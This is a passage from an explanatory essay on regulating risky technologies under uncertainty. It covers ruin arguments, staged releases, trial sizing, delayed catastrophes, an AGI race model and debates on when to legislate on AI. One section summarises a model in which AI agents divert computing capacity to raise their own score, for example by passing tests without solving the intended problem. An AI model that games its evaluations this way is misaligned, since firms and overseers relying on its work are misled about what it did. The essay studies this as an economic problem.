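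Nobody knows how much displacement by the bacterium the native soil organisms could survive. Because the bacterium spreads by itself, any release might take them into the critical zone, so the standard rules out release. That would cost farmers $100 million a year. Bishop and Scott describe the standard as a "soft constraint" that shows the public the price of protection. Here the regulator can state that price without knowing the probability or size of the harm.

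### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that no benefit can justify risking one kind of harm, which they call ruin. A gambler who loses everything cannot keep playing, so it no longer matters how good the next bet would have been. Mathematicians call such a state an absorbing barrier, because a process that reaches it never leaves. If each exposure carries an independent chance p of ruin, the chance of ruin after n exposures is

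1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows how a risk of 0.1% a year accumulates.

| Years | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Taleb and colleagues argue that anyone who finds one risk of total ruin acceptable has the same reason to accept the next, so people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. They add that ruin lasts forever, which makes the harm infinite, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite gain.

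Small risks accumulate. A regulator who approved 1,000 technologies, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing ruin, would run a total risk of 63%, even though each approval looked reasonable. This supports a limit on total risk. For example, to keep the chance of ruin below 1% over a century, the yearly risk from all sources together has to stay at about 0.01%.

But a single exposure carries a risk of only 0.1%. Ruin becomes certain only if exposures continue indefinitely and the risk does not fall fast enough. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, the chance of ruin ever occurring is only about 9.5%.

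The claim about infinite harm has the same weakness as maximin in the table with three states. If holding back also carries some chance of ruin, both options have an infinite expected loss, so expected loss cannot be used to rank them. As with Weitzman's dismal theorem, an infinite result shows that the calculation is no longer useful for comparing options.

Taleb and colleagues limit their principle to harm that could spread through an entire system and whose size has a fat tail, so that it doesn't forbid everything. They would leave small amounts of nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis, because the harm is local and well studied. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and which farmers grow over huge areas. They trust traditional breeding more because its changes are gradual, so harmful varieties can die out locally before they spread.

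However, a gene can spread around the world without destroying anything, and the paper does not show how a modified crop would lead to ruin. Taleb and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every path to harm in a complex system, but this would also apply to things they exempt. They accept antibiotics as long as their effects stay local, although resistant bacteria cross borders. They also consider the potato's introduction to Europe safe because farmers had developed the plant gradually, yet they use the Irish potato famine to illustrate the danger of growing one crop everywhere.

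The classification therefore matters more than the probability formula. The bacterium resembles a modified crop because it spreads and nobody can recall it. But if it could damage only one region, it would fall under ordinary risk management according to Taleb and colleagues' distinction between local harm and global ruin.

Some chance of ruin exists whatever people do, which raises another difficulty: a decision-maker has to ask whether an action raises or lowers the total risk. Taleb and colleagues argue that natural variation is safe for the planet as a whole because life has survived trillions of small changes over three billion years, though they acknowledge mass extinctions millions of years apart. But nobody would be alive to study a record that ended in total ruin, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

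Suppose the background risk of ruin is 0.01% a year, and a technology would halve it but add a one-time risk of 0.1%. After about 20 years, people are more likely to have survived with the technology than without it. Over a century, it reduces the total risk from about 1% to 0.6%. A rule against every avoidable risk of ruin would still reject the technology.

Taleb and colleagues answer that interventions meant to prevent disaster usually create new dangers, so it is better to stop whatever is causing the threat. This is sensible advice for threats that people cause, but it does not help with an asteroid strike, which people could not prevent by stopping any activity.

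### Looking for a better option

When every option can end in disaster, analysts can use robust decision making to look for options they have missed. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, helped develop the method. Analysts decide what result would be acceptable, use a model to test each option in hundreds or thousands of scenarios, and find the conditions in which it fails. They then redesign the option and retest it until it does acceptably well in a wide range of scenarios or they understand which failures they cannot avoid.

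In the three-state table, release fails if the technology is harmful, and holding back fails if only the technology can avert a disaster. Suppose the regulator could hold the technology back but keep it ready for an emergency. The loss would be 10 in every state, plus another 50 in a disaster because the technology would arrive late.

| Option | Benign | Harmful | Only the technology averts a disaster |
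|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Hold back but keep it ready | −10 | −10 | −60 |

For the bacterium, the new option might mean paying a laboratory to maintain a sealed stock and a factory to stay ready to produce more. If the regulator aims never to lose more than 100, only this option succeeds. Maximin and minimax regret now select it too, because its worst payoff is −60 and its largest regret is 110.

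The analyst chooses the scenarios, so the share in which an option succeeds is not its probability of success. If eleven scenarios are benign and one is harmful, release would succeed in 92% of them, whatever the real danger. The search also covers only the dangers that someone has put into the model. Bishop and Scott use "nescience" for decisions in which nobody can list all the possible outcomes. The regulator is in that position with the native soil organisms.

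## Releasing a technology while its harms are being learned

A regulator who cannot list every danger of a technology in advance may still discover some by releasing it gradually. The regulator must then decide how much to release, where, and what evidence would permit the next step. These decisions depend mainly on how people learn about the harm. Ecologists can test the soil bacterium on earthworms in a sealed greenhouse while farmers wait, and what they learn has a quasi-option value. But if some effect appears only when thousands of farms use the bacterium, waiting will not reveal it.

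### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one, such as generative AI, whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors using it can switch back, but others cannot. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to withdraw language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

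Let O and N be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, which grow at rates g_O and g_N. Let p be the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is, and η the chance that the sector is then stuck. Let d be the yearly damage as a multiple of N, and ρ the discount rate. In the simplest version of the model, the sector should use the new technology when

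N − O > pλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output the sector gains this year. On the right, pλη is the yearly chance of getting stuck in a disaster, and the bracket is the present value of the resulting loss. This loss is the old technology's output plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output.

Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. The odds that it is dangerous are multiplied by e^(−λ) each disaster-free year, so sectors with low potential damage should adopt it first and the others should follow. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, p starts at 20%, λ is 5%, η is one half, and damage ranges evenly across sectors from one to five times output. The discount rate is 4%, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. The table, calculated from their formula, shows the best share of sectors to have adopted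 the new technology.

| Years without a disaster | Probability of danger | Adoption if the technology grows 2.6% a year | Adoption if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates because the damage that a sector can reasonably risk is roughly inversely proportional to the probability of harm, p. A fall in p from 4% to 2% therefore doubles that damage, just as a much larger fall from 20% to 10% does.

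The faster-growing technology takes longer to reach every sector because its damage grows with its output. For a sector that is stuck with the technology forever, each dollar of net damage in the first year has a present value of $71 if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. The benefits also grow faster, but only a small part of them is lost in a short delay.

This result depends partly on the example's faster growth rate being just below the discount rate, which makes distant damage extremely important. At a discount rate of 5%, the faster technology would reach every sector in about 32 years, and the slower one in about 36. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that a stuck sector's damage is at least as large as its output. They find that without this assumption, faster growth can justify faster adoption.

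Firms will adopt a technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, firms treat damage of four times output as only two times output. With the slower-growing technology, about 92% of sectors then adopt within 30 years, instead of 29%. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know the damage in each one. A uniform tax cannot change the order in which sectors adopt, which is a problem if the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable.

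They therefore suggest letting sectors with low potential damage adopt the technology freely while barring the others until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, a term that more often means a supervised trial with a limited number of users. In their model, if firms in every sector ignore part of the damage, some version of this policy is always better than no regulation.

### Learning only from use

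In the table's example, no sector should use the slower-growing technology for the first 18 years, yet by then the probability of danger has fallen to 9%. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that people learn equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They also argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces what he calls "lab learning" with learning from use. His model has two periods. Releasing a technology at full scale brings a benefit b in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage D, which is larger than b. A smaller release scales both down. The chance of detecting a real harm in the first period equals the scale of release, so a release at 30% of full scale has a 30% chance of exposing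 it.

Let p be the chance that the technology is harmful and s the weight on the second period. If regulators can reverse the release, they should release at full scale when

p < (1 + s)b / (D + sb)

Someone who expected to learn nothing would apply the stricter rule p < b/D. Regulators who can learn from use may accept an expected loss in the first period, because they can stop if the technology proves harmful and keep the benefits if it does not.

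If they cannot reverse it, the best scale for the first release is

x = 1/2 + (b − pD) / [2sp(D − b)]

The scale cannot go below 0 or above 1, and releasing nothing may still be better. (The January 2024 manuscript contains algebra slips in both results. The versions here follow from its expressions for welfare.)

The table applies the model to a technology with a benefit of 1 and damage of 4. It gives the second period a weight of 0.9 and assumes a laboratory would have a 50% chance of detecting a real harm.

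| Chance of harm | Nothing to learn | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a 20% chance of harm, the expected benefit is positive, but regulators should delay an irreversible release until they have the laboratory's results, which agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman. At 27%, the expected benefit is negative, so regulators should release the technology only if they will learn from its use. In that case, even an irreversible release at 45% of full scale is worthwhile, because regulators could still withhold the other 55% if they learned that the technology was harmful.

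The two papers disagree about pace because they assume different things about whether learning depends on adoption. Neither assumption fits every harm. Gans notes that pre-release tests are common for drugs and building materials, but they work poorly when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. For example, a new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

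A regulator should therefore ask what kind of evidence would reveal each suspected harm. Laboratory work can come first, since it doesn't commit anyone to a release. If the remaining harms would appear only in use, further delay postpones the technology's benefits without revealing those harms. Gans also points out that preparing to limit a harm, for example by investing in defences against cyberattacks, can reduce the need to discover it early.

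### A limited trial followed by a decision

Developers and regulators may disagree about the danger even when they see the same evidence. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a two-stage policy for this situation. In the first stage, the regulator allows immediate release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm to everyone. If not, the regulator limits the developer to a beta test, a trial with a restricted number of users. In the second stage, the regulator uses the trial's results to decide whether to allow full release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

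The trial must be large enough to teach something without exposing too many people to harm. In their model, a trial with n users has a chance of (n/κ)^a of producing useful information, where κ is the number of users that guarantees it. The exponent a is between 0 and 1, so the first users teach the most. In a population of M people, the best trial size is

n = κ × (aΛM/κ)^(1/(1−a))

or κ, if that is smaller. Here Λ is the expected gain per person from a better-informed decision later, divided by the expected net loss from each additional trial user now, with each period weighted by its importance.

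Suppose the population is 10 million, a trial with 1 million users would guarantee information, a is 0.5 and Λ is 0.1. The best trial has 250,000 users and a 50% chance of producing information. If the expected loss from each trial user were twice as large, the best trial would have 62,500 users and a 25% chance.

Economists often recommend taxing harm instead of limiting an activity, but a tax may not prevent a harmful release if the developer thinks harm is less likely than the regulator does. Suppose a system is worth $100 to each user, and the regulator sees a 10% chance that it will do $2,000 of harm to other people for each user. The expected harm is $200 per user, more than the benefit, so the developer should not release it widely. A tax equal to the actual harm would discourage release if the developer agreed with the regulator. But a developer who thinks the chance of harm is 1%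 expects to pay only $20 per user and will go ahead. The tax is even weaker if the harm could exceed what the developer can pay.

The regulator could instead charge the expected $200 in advance. That would prevent a full release, but an optimistic developer would still run too large a trial, because it expects good results that will let it sell the system later. To correct for this, the regulator would have to base the tax on what the developer believes, and the developer could then reduce its bill by pretending to be more pessimistic.

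A limit on the number of users avoids this problem. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that no developer is more pessimistic than society, so every developer wants a trial at least as large as the limit and will run the largest one allowed. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what any developer believes. However, a limit cannot make an unusually cautious developer run a large enough trial. The policy is also best only according to society's beliefs, so it may needlessly delay a useful product if the developer's more optimistic view of the danger is correct.

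Their objection applies to taxes at a fixed rate per user. They acknowledge that a tax could work as well as a limit if it took all the revenue of any developer who chose the wrong number of users. Such a tax would, in practice, be a limit on the number of users.

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as an example of the trials their model predicts. In their model, a developer will voluntarily run a trial if the harm would affect the developer enough, but will include more users than is best for society. Project Glasswing is evidence that a developer may restrict a release to learn about risks, but it doesn't show whether the trial was the right size.

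### When a trial could change the decision

A trial is worth running only if its result could change the regulator's decision. Kaivanto derives the middle range, in which the regulator should wait and monitor, from signal detection theory, a method for deciding whether a noisy measurement indicates something real. The limits of that range depend on R, the expected loss from wrongly blocking a technology divided by the expected loss from wrongly allowing it.

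For example, suppose a test gives each system a danger score. Scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for safe systems and d for dangerous ones. The rule with the lowest expected cost blocks any system that scores above

c = d/2 + ln(R)/d

If d is 1 and R is 0.01, the cutoff is −4.1. Only about one safe system in 50,000 would score low enough for approval, so the regulator may as well refuse without testing. If R is 100, the cutoff is 5.1. Only about one dangerous system in 50,000 would fail, so the regulator may as well approve without testing.

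Suppose the regulator considers a test worthwhile only if a safe system has at least a 1% chance of passing and a dangerous one has at least a 1% chance of failing. If d is 1, testing is worthwhile for any R between about 0.06 and 17. If the test is weaker and d is 0.5, the range shrinks to between 0.28 and 3.6. Kaivanto adds that people who distrust the science will act as if d were zero. Each group will then support or oppose the technology based on its own view of the costs, regardless of the test results.

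A supervised trial can move a technology into the middle range by limiting how long the technology is used and how many people it affects. If full release has an R of 0.01, the regulator should refuse it. But if a trial reduces the harm from a wrong approval enough to raise R to 0.5, the trial may be worth running. A trial does not help with the bacterium if it could spread to the whole region, because a mistaken trial would then be as harmful as a mistaken release.

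### Harm that arrives late

A trial may seem successful because the harm has not had time to appear. Liski and Salanié (2026) study this problem in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*. Their model applies to any quantity that people can raise or lower, such as carbon dioxide in the air or the number of people infected in an epidemic. If the quantity exceeds an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe that nobody can detect until it arrives, after a random delay. They note that people may already have set off a catastrophic melting of the Greenland ice sheet without knowing it.

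They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has arrived:

Legacy = P(triggered but not yet arrived) / P(not yet arrived)

Suppose people raised the quantity once, t years ago, with a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, and the average delay is T years. Then

Legacy = 0.2e^(−t/T) / (0.8 + 0.2e^(−t/T))

After 20 years without a catastrophe, the legacy is practically zero if the average delay is one year, 8.4% if it is 20 years, and 17% if it is 100 years. So 20 years without a catastrophe is strong evidence of safety only when the harm would normally appear much sooner.

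The same calculation can help a regulator decide how far apart to space the stages of a release. Suppose each of the first four stages has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, and the average delay before harm appears is ten years. If the stages are a year apart and nothing has gone wrong a year after the fourth, the legacy is still 16%, compared with an initial estimate of 20%. If the stages are ten years apart and nothing has gone wrong ten years after the fourth, it is 3.4%. With yearly stages, a regulator could mistake four years without visible harm for four successful tests, though they provide little evidence of safety.

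Earlier models usually assumed one of two extremes. In some, catastrophe follows immediately when people cross the threshold, so survival proves that the current level is safe. In others, a catastrophe is certain to come eventually, and people can only delay it or limit the damage. Liski and Salanié connect the two. When the damage depends little on the level at which catastrophe strikes, they find that people should stop raising the quantity, Q, when

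Gain from a slightly higher Q = h/(h + ρ) × [(1 − legacy) × H × D + legacy × D′]

Here h is the yearly rate at which a triggered catastrophe arrives, and ρ is the discount rate. H is the chance per unit of increase that the threshold lies just ahead, if people haven't already crossed it. D is the damage from a catastrophe at the current level, and D′ is the additional damage from raising the level by one unit. The first term in the brackets is the harm from possibly triggering a catastrophe, and the second is the harm from worsening one already on its way.

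If D′ is small, a higher legacy is a reason to take more risk. Holding back would protect little, so it is better to enjoy the benefits while they last. In a simulated epidemic where the planner prioritizes the economy, infections start at 32 on the model's scale. If past infections have certainly not triggered a collapse of the health system, the planner lets infections rise to 50. As the legacy increases, the planner lets them rise further, up to a limit of 110.

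If D′ is large, a higher legacy is a reason to retreat. Liski and Salanié compare this to a skater on thin ice who hears a crack and turns back, since falling in is less dangerous near the shore. In a second simulation, the planner gives priority to preventing deaths, and infections start at 230. The best policy is a strict lockdown. If no collapse follows, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming and gradually lets infections return to 230. A higher legacy makes the lockdown longer, but infections still return to 230.

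They use the model to suggest why Sweden imposed fewer restrictions than Finland and Norway during the Covid pandemic. Sweden may have believed that a catastrophe was already under way, while its neighbours hoped to prevent one. That explanation fits their results poorly, because the planner never reduces infections in the first simulation, and in the second, a stronger belief that catastrophe is coming leads to a stricter lockdown.

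The regulator should ask whether reducing a new technology's use now would limit the damage if people had already triggered a catastrophe. It might for a computer program that companies can switch off, but it would not for the bacterium, which nobody can recall.

### What a trial cannot reveal

Some harms appear only when almost everyone uses a technology. Suppose a trading program is harmless when a few investors use it but causes a crash when most do, because they all sell at once. A trial with 1% of investors would include only about 0.01% of the pairs of investors who might react to each other, so the trial could run for years without showing any sign of the danger.

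Under Guerreiro and colleagues' formula, a small trial is worth little in such cases. If only full release to all 10 million people in the earlier example would guarantee information, and the other numbers stay the same, the best trial has 25,000 users and only a 5% chance of revealing anything. A larger trial would be more informative but would expose more people to harm.

Rare harms cause a similar problem even when users do not affect each other. If none of 10,000 trial users suffers a serious injury, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. With 100 million users, that could still mean 30,000 injuries. The regulator should therefore decide before the trial what injury rate would be acceptable at full scale, and enroll enough users to detect it.

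Regulators also have to be able to stop a trial. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that only the first period matters when a release is irreversible, so information has no value and the regulator should approve or refuse the technology outright. That is too strict when people cannot withdraw a technology but can prevent its further spread. Gans's model shows that releasing part of such a technology can still be worthwhile to learn whether to release the rest.

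The regulator may only be able to approve or refuse the bacterium, because bad results from a trial could arrive too late for the regulator to act on them. The regulator could safely test the strain that depends on a chemical supplied by farmers. But that trial would not show what the original strain would do if it spread across the region, so the regulator could use the results to approve the dependent strain but not the original.

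## Who gets to wait: regulators, developers and rivals

The regulator can keep the soil bacterium out of the ground only if nobody else releases it. Suppose a neighbouring country is about to approve the same strain, which will then spread across the border. Waiting five years would prevent no damage but would still cost farmers $458 million in savings. Immediate release is better by that amount whether the possible damage is $200 billion or $200 trillion.

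Waiting can be worthwhile even when there is a rival. If the chance of $200 billion in damage is 1%, waiting is better unless the neighbour is more than about 77% likely to release the bacterium immediately. The usual option-value rules leave out rivals. They assume that the decision-maker can prevent the harm by waiting and would bear the loss from acting too soon.

### A race in which the catastrophe cancels out

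Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, drops both assumptions. The paper, first posted in December 2025, models two players, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every human cognitive task. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, and S the share of its value that goes to whoever comes second. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. The expected payoffs are:

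Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because the follower suffers as much as the leader. It therefore cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above

V_P = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

However, the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V is above

V_S = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

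Tan calls the range between these values, V_P < V < V_S, the "suicide region". There, each player would rather deploy than come second, even though deploying has a negative expected payoff. The region exists if D is greater than SI/[(1 − 2S)(1 − π)], which is true of any positive D when the winner takes everything. (Tan's version of this condition mistakenly includes V, and a later proposition gets the sign of the gap between the thresholds wrong, but neither slip changes the argument.)

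Suppose the winner takes everything, deployment costs $10 billion, and AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. The table shows how the thresholds change with the loss. The last column gives the threshold for a planner who counts both players' losses and would deploy only if V exceeded [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π.

| Loss to each player, D ($ billion) | Leading beats following above | Leader expects a gain above | Both together expect a gain above |
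|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 | 2,512.5 | 5,012.5 |

A larger catastrophe makes deployment less desirable but does not discourage either racer. Tan infers that a limited disaster that shows how bad a larger one could be (a "warning shot") would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

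Tan describes the value of waiting as effectively zero, but the model does not calculate it. Its thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment, and Tan leaves the price of the option to future research. That price could be high, because in the model π rises with the time spent on safety research, t:

π = 1 − e^(−λt)

If λ is 0.2 a year, eight years of research bring π to about 80%, and another eight bring it to about 96%. With V at $100 billion and D at $1 trillion, deploying after eight years costs the two players together $330 billion on average, while deploying after sixteen years gains them about $6 billion, before discounting. The two players together benefit from waiting, but neither can secure that benefit alone.

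The result depends most on what each player expects the other to do. Tan's follower payoff assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys at the same moment with the same chance of safety. Let h be the probability of that, and suppose both players get zero if neither deploys. With S at zero, deploying is better than waiting only if

πV − I > (1 − h)(1 − π)D

The loss cancels out completely only when h is 100%. In the example with V at $100 billion, a player should deploy if h is above 65% when D is $1 trillion, or above 96.5% when D is $10 trillion. If each player expects the other to hold back, neither gains by deploying, so mutual restraint is stable.

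Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear stand-off, in which the threshold for a first strike rises with the cost of war. The nuclear formula matches the one for V_S when S is zero, because Tan assumes that a country that does not strike will survive. The difference between the two cases is that h is 0 for nuclear weapons and 1 for AGI.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in a 2025 RAND study that restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the study's players have not yet started racing, whereas rivals in the AGI race are already accelerating by default. Tan's evidence is faster development in the United States and China and OpenAI's 2024 decision to disband a safety team. This shows that developers value speed, but not that a rival would certainly deploy a system it expected to cause a catastrophe.

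The result also assumes that the danger is the same whichever player deploys. If a player thinks its own system is safer, the catastrophe no longer cancels out, and its advantage from leading increases by D(π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the example with D at $1 trillion, a player who believes its system is one percentage point safer gains a premium of $10 billion. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy at any positive V. If both players believe their own system is safer, a greater fear of catastrophe speeds up the race, even though at least one of them must be wrong. A player who thought its rival's system was safer would have a reason to hold back.

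### Making delay worthwhile again

To restore caution, a regulator could impose a liability, P, that only the leader pays if the system proves unsafe. With S at zero, the leader would then deploy only if V exceeded [I + (1 − π)P]/π. This matches the planner's threshold when

P = 2D

A polluter normally has to pay only for harm to others, because its own losses already discourage it from polluting. In Tan's race, a player suffers its own loss whether it leads or follows, so that loss does not discourage it. The liability therefore has to cover the player's own loss as well as the harm to others.

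Nobody could collect such a payment after human extinction. Tan therefore proposes that developers post the money in advance, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. The formula applies the liability only if the system proves unsafe, but under this proposal an uncertified developer would lose the money even if the system were safe. Because that loss is certain, the penalty can be smaller, at 2(1 − π)D, which in the example is $400 billion instead of $2 trillion.

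Tan acknowledges that no company or government could post twice the cost of global ruin, and considers liability more practical for severe disasters that people would survive. A smaller liability still raises the threshold. But somebody has to enforce it on every racer, and a national regulator cannot enforce it on a foreign government. If only one racer faced the liability, the other would still have the same reason to deploy first.

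Sharing the prize works differently, because it makes coming second less frightening. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to share the profits from AGI. The follower's share would have to be at least

S = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

In the example, this share is about 49%, and at that level nobody deploys at an expected loss. With a liability of 2D, a leader who deploys at the planner's threshold expects to lose $200 billion, the same as the follower. The liability makes the leader wait until the two players together would gain, but it does not remove the fear of losing. A windfall clause also needs an enforceable promise, since a winner that dominated its rival could refuse to share.

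### Private and social returns to AI capacity

Firms can invest too much when a loss would hit all of them, even if they aren't racing each other. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models many small firms that each install computing capacity and hand it to an AI agent. The agent uses some of the capacity for useful work and diverts the rest to raising its own score, for example by passing a test without solving the intended problem. Diversion across the economy raises the probability of a loss that hits every firm. Each firm adds so little to this risk that it treats the risk as fixed when deciding how much to invest.

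The market partly limits how much capacity agents divert from useful work. As they divert more, the remaining useful work becomes scarcer and more valuable, which gives them a reason to return to it. This incentive weakens as the danger rises, because the shared loss would reduce business income but not the agent's score.

If all firms expand together in a one-sector economy, society gains less than each firm expects. The difference between the social and private returns to another unit of capacity, in units of welfare, is

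β(k₀ − μ) + β(k − k₀) + βq′x ln ρ

Here β is the weight on future welfare, and μ is the extra profit that one firm expects, as a share of output. The proportional increase in output when all firms expand is k₀ if the danger stays fixed and k if it adjusts. The expansion adds x to total diversion, each unit of which raises the probability of the common loss by q′, and ρ is the share of output that survives the loss. In the ordinary case, all three terms are negative:

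- Expansion raises wages, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more.
- The greater danger then makes useful work less rewarding still.
- People also become more likely to suffer the loss itself.

In Pinter's example, firms add capacity until the benefit to the owner of another unit only equals its cost, 0.200 in units of welfare. That unit's benefit to society is only 0.141. Welfare is highest when firms install about 14% less capacity than they would choose. The parameters are illustrative, so the example supports the conclusion that firms invest too much, but not a 14% cut in real investment.

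With two sectors, adding AI capacity can even reduce diversion overall. Suppose one sector makes software, the other makes devices, and consumers need both. If device makers install more AI capacity, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Software agents then have more reason to do useful work, and their diversion can fall by more than any increase among device agents. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert about 61% of capacity in one sector and 0.25% in the other. Firms invest too little in the sector with almost no diversion, so a small tax on its capacity would reduce welfare, while a tax on the other sector would increase it.

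The result also reverses in a one-sector economy if agents respond to one more unit of expected diversion by diverting more than one extra unit themselves. That case deserves less weight, because small errors in agents' expectations would push the economy away from that equilibrium. The two-sector case is a more serious problem for a regulator who wants to tax all AI capacity at one rate, because they would need to know where diversion happens and how the sectors depend on each other.

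### Should legislators wait?

Option reasoning can also support opposite policies on regulation. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that legislators also hold an option, because they can regulate AI now or keep their authority in reserve until they see where problems arise. He adds that waiting does not leave AI ungoverned, since the US federal government already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, and powers to protect consumers and recall products.

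The option to legislate later is valuable only if a bad law is hard to undo. Rinehart leaves this implicit, but Winter and Bullock (2026) state in *Radical Optionality* that regulatory systems tend to persist once governments have chosen them. Their example is a bill, vetoed by California's governor in 2024, that would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. Updating the threshold would have required another bill.

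Winter and Bullock nevertheless want governments to act immediately. Their proposal, radical optionality, would have governments defer heavy rules but start building the ability to impose them. Governments would hire experts, test models, protect whistleblowers and require developers to report on their systems. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on this preparation because they think it would barely slow innovation, though it would cost taxpayers money.

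They reach a different policy from Rinehart because they count more things as irreversible. Hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, and governments cannot recover that time once a danger is obvious. Nobody can take back a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) if a foreign government steals them. A broad federal ban on state AI laws would also be hard to reverse, since Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban of this kind from a budget bill.

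An invented example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new kind of AI system will do $500 billion of harm. A strict law would prevent the harm but cost $60 billion in lost innovation, and legislators could not repeal it. They can wait and pass the law only if the danger proves real, but they may then be too late. Preparation costs $5 billion. The table gives the expected cost of each policy in billions of dollars.

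| Chance of acting too late | Strict law now | Wait without preparing | Prepare and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, prepared or not | 60 | 22 | 27 |
| 60% unprepared, 10% prepared | 60 | 72 | 27 |
| 60% unprepared, 50% prepared | 60 | 72 | 67 |

Rinehart's policy is best if existing agencies would usually respond in time. Winter and Bullock's is best if a government would usually respond in time only if it had prepared. If even a prepared government would often be too late, the best policy is a strict law now, which both sides oppose. The best policy therefore depends on how quickly harm could become irreversible compared with how quickly a government could act. Developers keep deploying systems while legislators wait, so legislators could still be able to pass a law after it is too late to prevent the harm.

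The table also assumes that legislators cannot repeal the law. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, recommends rules with scheduled reviews as the default for emerging technologies. Suppose the strict law cost $15 billion before its first review and $45 billion afterwards, and legislators kept it only if the danger proved real. Its expected cost would fall to $24 billion, close to the best alternative in the table's first row and lower than every alternative in the other rows. Legislators would save this money only if officials could still find out whether the danger was real while the law was in force, and if companies that had adapted to the law did not lobby to keep it.

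The weak point of preparation is deciding when to stop waiting. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect when a specified event occurs, but they do not say which event should trigger heavy regulation. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) concedes that agencies might misuse new powers and that people may disagree about when AI has become advanced enough to require heavy regulation. Without an agreed trigger, a government could prepare for years and still find all the evidence inconclusive.

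### Delay as a strategy

If uncertainty justifies delay, anyone who benefits from delay has a reason to keep the decision uncertain. Wesseler and Zhao (2019) call this the "ugly" side of option-based policy in *Real Options and Environmental Policies*. They write that interested parties may try to postpone a policy by influencing its downside risks, and that economists need to study this more.

The tactic works because the value of learning depends only on the bad outcome. If the earlier $84 project will actually pay either $9 or $15 a year, the planner should invest immediately. An opponent can make waiting a year seem better by persuading the planner that the lower payment would be less than $7.80, without disputing the $15.

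The fertiliser manufacturer could use this tactic against the soil bacterium, and an AI developer could use it against a safety law by exaggerating its harms. People can also prolong uncertainty by withholding or destroying evidence. Whatever their intentions, the protesters who destroyed a plot in the French maize trial left economists with less data for judging whether the crop was worth approving.

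Besides a named study and a deadline, the regulator therefore needs access to the original data, and nobody who gains from delay should control the research. The regulator can also decide in advance what happens if the study fails. If a developer has the only evidence about its system and does not provide it, the regulator could refuse approval at the deadline. If an opponent obstructs the study, the deadline could count in the developer's favour. Such a rule would penalise either side for prolonging the doubt, though the regulator would need to work out who was responsible for the missing evidence.

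### When households would block AI

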